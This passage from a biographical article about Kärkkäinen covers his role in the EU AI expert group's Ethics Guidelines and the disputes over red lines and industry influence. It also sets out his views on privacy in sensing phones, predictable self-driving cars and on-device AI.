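The group discussed the public sector again in its final document, in July 2020. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), an industry association whose director general belonged to the group, summarised the result in terms that suited its own members. It said that the main obstacles to AI in government, healthcare and manufacturing were a lack of skills, shared data and digital infrastructure, and that citizens were already well protected. Kärkkäinen's part in this document is unknown.

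### The seven requirements, and what his signature means

The Ethics Guidelines of April 2019 are the group's best-known work. They define Trustworthy AI as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness is a separate condition because a system can do harm even if its makers mean well. From EU fundamental rights the group took four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. These are too abstract for an engineer to apply, so the group derived seven requirements from them:

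1. **Human agency and oversight.** People keep the ability to make their own decisions and to supervise the system.
2. **Technical robustness and safety.** The system withstands attacks, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback plan.
3. **Privacy and data governance.** The operator protects personal data, looks after its quality and controls who has access.
4. **Transparency.** Others can trace and explain what the system did, and users know what they are dealing with.
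5. **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** The makers avoid unfair bias, design for people of all abilities and consult those affected.
6. **Societal and environmental wellbeing.** The makers consider the effects on the environment, society and democracy.
7. **Accountability.** Auditors can examine the system, its operators report harm, and people who suffer harm can get redress.

The requirements can conflict; for example, a more accurate system may be harder to explain. After public comments on the draft, the group added a section on such trade-offs. Developers may weigh one requirement against another, but some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, developers should not go ahead with the system in that form.

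The guidelines also contain a list of questions for checking a system against each requirement. The members wanted to test the list on real cases before publication, but had only nine months for the whole document. Smuha recounts that they proposed a pilot phase instead. Organisations could test the list until December 2019, and the group revised it into the Assessment List of July 2020.

All this is not necessarily Kärkkäinen's own opinion, even though he belonged to the group and every member signed. The members issued the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) "without prejudice to the individual position of its members on specific points". According to a similar notice on the first page of the final version, members support the framework as a whole but do not necessarily agree with every statement in it.

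Under the group's rules, a member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. Kärkkäinen's signature is therefore fair evidence that he supported the seven requirements as a framework, but not that any particular sentence was his view, especially on a subject that divided the group. The members argued until the last hour of their last meeting about artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that could learn any intellectual task a human can. Some considered it a long-term risk that belonged in the guidelines, and others did not. The compromise they signed does not show which side he was on, so his interviews are a better source for his opinions.

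### Industry's weight and the missing red lines

Critics thought companies had too much influence on the result. Membership changed during the two years, and *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022) gives the final membership as 50 experts, with 23 from industry, 17 from universities, six from civil society and four from public bodies. Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, told the European Parliament that the group needed firms of different sizes from different sectors to cover its subjects. Kärkkäinen worked at Nokia throughout the mandate and moved to Huawei after it ended.

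The best-known critic was himself a member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger. When the guidelines came out, he complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that pressure from industry had led the group to drop its "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should rule out.

The Commission's records support part of this. In the October 2018 slides, "Red Lines" is one of the four planned parts of the guidelines, and its rapporteurs are "Thomas & Urs", evidently Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando. The published guidelines instead list "critical concerns", among them covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons. This is a considerable change, because developers need only think carefully before building something that raises a concern, whereas a red line would have meant not building it. The slides and agendas do not show who wanted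 the change.

Smuha disputes that industry could dictate the text. The group adopted its documents by consensus and would have voted only if consensus had failed, so no camp could impose its views on the others. She adds that the members often did not split into companies against everyone else on the most controversial points, such as artificial general intelligence and whether to include a principle of beneficence, the duty to do good.

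The argument about consensus doesn't really rebut Metzinger's complaint, which was about a deletion. A consensus rule makes it easier to remove a passage than to keep it, because a determined minority can refuse to accept the passage. Smuha's observation about the divisions is better evidence against a single industry bloc, but her examples do not include the red lines. As the group's coordinator, she also had an interest in defending the process.

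A related accusation was "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. Several commenters on the draft thought it blurred the difference between ethics and law. In response, the group had a few members review the text for this. They made "lawful" a separate condition of Trustworthy AI, and the final version states that the guidelines are no substitute for regulation. Smuha also points out that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so critics who wanted a law should have addressed the Commission.

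Some of what Metzinger had found missing came back two months later. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by an organisation that members of the group had founded, highlights the ban on mass scoring and a call to "define red lines" in dialogue with stakeholders. The ban is in the public-sector chapter, on which Kärkkäinen had worked as rapporteur. It is not known what position, if any, he took on it. The digital rights organisation Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was a member of the group, thought the recommendations still did not go far enough. In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, it asked for concrete policies to enforce human rights instead of the promotion of "so-called" trustworthy AI.

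Kärkkäinen's position in this dispute is unclear. The Commission's reports of the early meetings attribute almost nothing to individual members, and his employer's interests are a poor guide to what he argued.

### From guidelines to the AI Act

The group's thinking about regulation changed during its first year. According to the European Commission, the prevailing opinion in the transparency and accountability sessions of the September 2018 workshop was that AI needed no rules beyond existing law. In June 2019 the group asked policymakers to consider compulsory assessments for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. The Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed a law in 2021.

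That law, the EU AI Act, came into force in August 2024. Its preamble repeats the seven requirements as non-binding principles. For high-risk systems, legislators turned several of them into legal duties, including human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency. They left environmental wellbeing largely to voluntary codes.

Two of the public-sector proposals also have counterparts in the Act. The Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision about them, as *Challenges in AI Public Procurement* describes. It also bans social scoring, but only where the scores lead to unjustified treatment or to disadvantages in an unrelated part of life, a narrower ban than the group had proposed. The ban has been in effect since February 2025. Many of the duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026,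 but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

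## What he has said about trusted devices and predictable machines

Kärkkäinen's opinions are on record mainly in two long interviews, one from 2011 about phones and one from his time in Kuopio about AI. Nokia published the first and the University of Eastern Finland published the second, each while it employed him. Both are friendly portraits, and neither interviewer pressed him hard. Some of the ideas go back to 2008, when he was Nokia's "Chief Visionary".

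### Phones that sense their owners

In July 2008 Kärkkäinen told the news agency AFP that Nokia was testing phones that could help diagnose illnesses in places far from a doctor. The company had also sent a hundred cars onto California roads to test whether GPS in phones could improve traffic forecasts. He called the results encouraging, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Print a phone, or grow it in a pot* (2008). A Nokia blogger asked in *Nokia's mobile doctors of the future* (2008), now hosted by Microsoft, whether readers would trust a phone with matters of life and death, and whether people without medical training could use one for diagnosis.

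That September he gave a talk in Espoo, near Helsinki. Another of the old Nokia posts, Microsoft's *Vision of the future* (2008), describes the "Happy City Map" he presented there, which would use stress sensors in phones to show where in a city people were most relaxed. The audience laughed, but he was serious. He also wanted to abolish the user manual: "If you need a manual, then the system doesn't behave in a proper way". In other words, a machine should do what people already expect of it, and years later he said much the same about cars.

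By 2011 he was also worried about what phones could reveal. He told Nokia Conversations about an MIT study of people's behaviour in San Francisco that had sorted them into "tribes". One tribe might eat in a certain kind of restaurant at certain hours, and knowing this helps in sending enough taxis. But anyone who knows where people eat can guess what they eat, and from their diet predict which diseases they will get. An insurer could then work out what to charge them for health insurance. "Do we really want that?" he asked.

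Each step in this chain is only a guess about any one person. Someone who spends every lunch hour in a burger restaurant may order salad or work in the kitchen. But an insurer doesn't have to be right about individuals. If a tribe's medical bills are ten percent above average, a ten percent surcharge on every member covers the difference. Wrong guesses therefore make his worry more serious, because people would be paying for habits they don't have.

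He thought customers would protect themselves, and asked who would buy a phone that gave away their secrets. This was too optimistic, as people bought billions of smartphones over the following decade, and many of the apps on them passed users' locations to advertisers.

Kärkkäinen expected phones to measure pulse and temperature one day. He wanted to pool the readings anonymously so that health officials could use live data to spot an outbreak, locate it and treat people before it spread. He said the device had to be "more private and trusted" for this, and he wanted Nokia to build it. Bob Iannucci, the head of Nokia Research Center, had already suggested in The Next Web's *What's your Nokia phone capable of in 2015?* (2008) that phones could help track disease by sensing body temperature, because American disease statistics were too coarse to show how many people in a county were infected.

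Kärkkäinen didn't explain how the data would stay anonymous. Removing the names is not enough, because a phone's owner can be identified from the addresses where it is every night and every working day. However, officials looking for an outbreak don't need to follow individuals. Each phone could report only a fever and a district, and the officials could receive only daily totals, which would still show a sudden rise. The method fails only where so few people live that a total of one identifies a particular person.

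He also wanted phones to combine location, web searches and physical activity into health advice, and to warn their owners when they had been eating too much of the wrong food. This wish is harder to reconcile with privacy, because the phone has to draw the same conclusions about diet and disease that he did not want insurers to use. The advice is only safe if those conclusions stay on the phone or go to someone the owner trusts. He considered thought-controlled phones possible but saw a similar problem with them, asking how one could build them and "avoid letting your thoughts go everywhere."

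Some of his other expectations from 2011 show how hard it is to predict which technology will arrive first. He said that speech recognition was still not ready after 50 years of work, and that the best interface for him was a single button. He was more hopeful about nanotechnology, whose benefits "could be just around the corner". Within a few years, deep learning greatly improved speech recognition, and talking to a phone became ordinary, but controlling one by thought did not.

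### Who is responsible for a tool

When the Nokia interviewer asked whether phone companies were now playing God, Kärkkäinen said no. He said Nokia's researchers explored what was possible and supplied the tools, while "norms and rules in society" determined what people did with them. He added that he believed Nokia wanted to do things the proper way.

This common defence of technology companies works for simple tools such as a kitchen knife, whose maker cannot decide what people cut with it. But the designers of the phone he wanted decide what it records, where it stores the data and who can read them. If the phone sends its owner's movements to a server, no norm about polite behaviour will stop an insurer from buying them, whereas an insurer cannot buy data that never leave the phone. His own wish for a trusted device therefore contradicts the idea that responsibility begins with the user.

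The two statements are compatible if "norms and rules" also apply to the companies. European law has since moved in this direction with the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, which requires organisations that process personal data to build protection into their systems from the start. It is a rule set by society, as he wanted, but it covers how systems are designed as well as how they are used.

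During the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, Apple and Google built a system into their phones that warned people who had been near an infected person. The phones exchanged random codes by Bluetooth and compared them on the device, and the two companies barred health authorities' apps that used the system from collecting location data. This was close to Kärkkäinen's private and trusted device. But Apple and Google, rather than governments, had decided that authorities could not use the system to map an outbreak, which was the benefit he had hoped for.

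### Three stages of a self-driving car

In 2008 Kärkkäinen listed self-driving cars among the things to expect within ten years. In the later interview with the University of Eastern Finland, he explained why they are difficult. The interview is undated, but it describes his professorship as fixed-term, so it almost certainly appeared between September 2023 and August 2025. In the university's *Professorin, sulatetut järjestelmät, tehtävän tehtäväntäyttöseloste ja dekaanin ehdotus* (2025), a faculty paper in Finnish, the dean proposed an open-ended appointment from 31 August 2025, funded by a donation from the city of Kuopio. The rector had the final decision, but the proposal probably explains why the university still lists him as a professor.

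He divides the design of a self-driving car into three stages. The first is to see the road and steer along it, which he calls easy as long as the road is empty. The second is to predict what other people will do, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Nobody can write down rules for this, so the system has to learn it from an enormous number of observations. The third is to use these predictions to plan a reasonable route.

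The third stage is ethics. Kärkkäinen thinks the most difficult question about driverless cars is how to make them drive predictably. He argues that if society lets in machines that obey the law but ignore social norms, there will be more unpredictability, fear and confusion. Public debate has often been about whom a car should hit if it cannot avoid a crash. Kärkkäinen considers whether a car may run people over an essential question, but a less difficult one.

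He gives no example, but a simple one shows why this matters. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 36 kilometres per hour, or 10 metres per second. A person stands at a pedestrian crossing, looking at a phone. A human driver would see that this person is not about to cross, slow down a little and go on. The driverless car is less sure and brakes hard, which is perfectly legal. Another car is following 10 metres behind, and brakes equally hard once its driver reacts. Both cars need the same distance to brake, so the driver behind avoids a crash only if

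$$\text{gap} > \text{speed} \times \text{reaction time}$$

A driver who expects the stop may react in 0.75 seconds. The car travels 7.5 metres in that time and stops with 2.5 metres to spare. A driver who has also seen the pedestrian, and is sure that nobody will stop, may need 1.5 seconds. The car then travels 15 metres, 5 more than the gap, and hits the car in front. The driver behind is legally to blame for following too closely, but the two cases differ only in what that driver expected.

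The car in this example failed at the second stage as well as the third, because it misread the pedestrian. The stages are harder to separate than Kärkkäinen's list suggests. People on the road constantly predict each other, so a car has to understand what they will do and what they expect it to do.

An incident in San Francisco supports his point about confusion. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out many of the city's traffic lights. Drivers in California must treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign and take turns, which people usually manage with a glance or a wave. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, said that its cars could follow this rule too, but that some sent requests to remote staff to confirm what the cars had detected. There were so many requests at once that cars stood still for longer than usual and added to the traffic jams. The cars were waiting as a precaution,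 but the people behind them could not tell why.

But a car that behaves oddly is not necessarily dangerous. Waymo reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. Such figures are less useful for judging fear, since people can be afraid of a car that is statistically safe.

Norms are also an awkward standard for a manufacturer because following some of them is illegal. Many American drivers roll slowly through a stop sign when the junction is empty. Tesla programmed some of its cars to do the same, and in 2022 it recalled about 54,000 of them in the United States to remove the feature. Kärkkäinen does not say what a car should do when the law and the norm conflict.

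One could argue that the law is a better source of predictability than norms. Traffic rules are public and apply to everyone, whereas norms differ between Helsinki and Naples and nobody has written them all down. If driverless cars followed the rules strictly, people could learn what to expect from them. Until they had learned this, they would share the road with two kinds of driver, and Kärkkäinen seems to have this period in mind. People could also exploit the cars' predictability, since pedestrians who know that a car will always stop can step out in front of it whenever they like.

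In 2011, the norms Kärkkäinen discussed applied to the person using the phone. A driverless car has no driver to follow norms, so its makers have to build them in. He says that a computer must be taught how to drive in traffic, which gives its makers far more responsibility than he gave phone companies. His distinction between law and norms also fits the expert group's Ethics Guidelines, which treat being lawful and being ethical as separate conditions. However, many traffic norms are merely conventions, such as letting another car merge, which is useful mainly because everyone expects it.

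### Energy, ChatGPT on phones and reliability

Kärkkäinen also told the university that the problem of AI's energy use should be solved soon, so that ChatGPT, for example, could run on mobile phones. He evidently meant that the phone should compute the answers itself, since people could already use ChatGPT through an app that sends each question to a data centre.

The main obstacles are memory and power. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and the processor has to use a large share of them for every word it produces. GPT-3, a forerunner of the first ChatGPT, had 175 billion. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, many times the working memory of a phone. Constantly moving so much data drains the battery and produces heat. Kärkkäinen had named heat in 2011 as the obstacle to very thin phones.

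Engineers have since made smaller models and stored each number less precisely. A model with three billion numbers at half a byte each needs about 1.5 gigabytes. Google put a small language model, Gemini Nano, on its Pixel 8 Pro phone in December 2023, and Apple introduced one with about three billion numbers in 2024. Such models can summarise messages or suggest replies without sending the text off the phone, which also brings phones closer to the private device he wanted in 2011. The strongest models still run in data centres, so his hope has come true for simple tasks but not for everything that ChatGPT can do.

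He also expects computing to help produce energy, and mentions fusion power plants, which need real-time technical computation. Many experimental fusion reactors hold an extremely hot plasma in place with magnets, which a computer has to keep adjusting as the plasma moves. This is a typical task for an embedded system, where a late answer is useless.

Kärkkäinen expects AI to spread in medicine and in legal work, such as drafting and analysing contracts. "Above all, new systems must be reliable", he says, and he wants a new generation of experts who notice when the reality created by AI is not real. He doesn't elaborate, but he may mean invented facts, fake images or faulty simulations. All three can look right, so the expert must know the subject well enough to check them against something else. He had faced this problem himself with the simulated people in the 2019 blood-flow study.

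Experts are therefore a limited safeguard. A lawyer can check one contract but not thousands a day, and a passenger cannot check a car's decisions at all. For such uses the system itself has to be reliable, but Kärkkäinen does not say how reliable it should be or who should test it.

### Talks in 2018

He spoke in public about AI policy several times in 2018. On 19 June, eight days before the expert group first met, he took part in a lunchtime debate on AI and ethics that the European Internet Forum organised in the European Parliament. The other invited speakers were the Commission official Lucilla Sioli and the roboticist Raja Chatila (EIF, 2018). The forum asked the speakers what Europe should do first to help ensure that AI respects human rights around the world.

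He was a speaker at the RTO Innovation Summit in Brussels on 6 and 7 November, where, according to AIT's *RTO Innovation Summit 2018* (2018), ten European research organisations discussed how applied research could strengthen Europe's competitive position. DIGITALEUROPE (2018) also lists him on the programme of a workshop there on 7 November, "AI without frontiers: the EU gameplay", with Sioli, Chatila and Ursula Pachl of BEUC. The next day he was due to lead the expert group's session on the public sector. The announcements list the subjects and speakers but don't include his arguments.

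Kärkkäinen has made no known statement, in English or Finnish, about catastrophic risks from AI or about alignment, the problem of making advanced AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He may have discussed these subjects at the 2018 events or within the expert group. In the two long interviews, he names four dangers: loss of privacy, unpredictable machines, unreliable systems and people who mistake AI output for reality.
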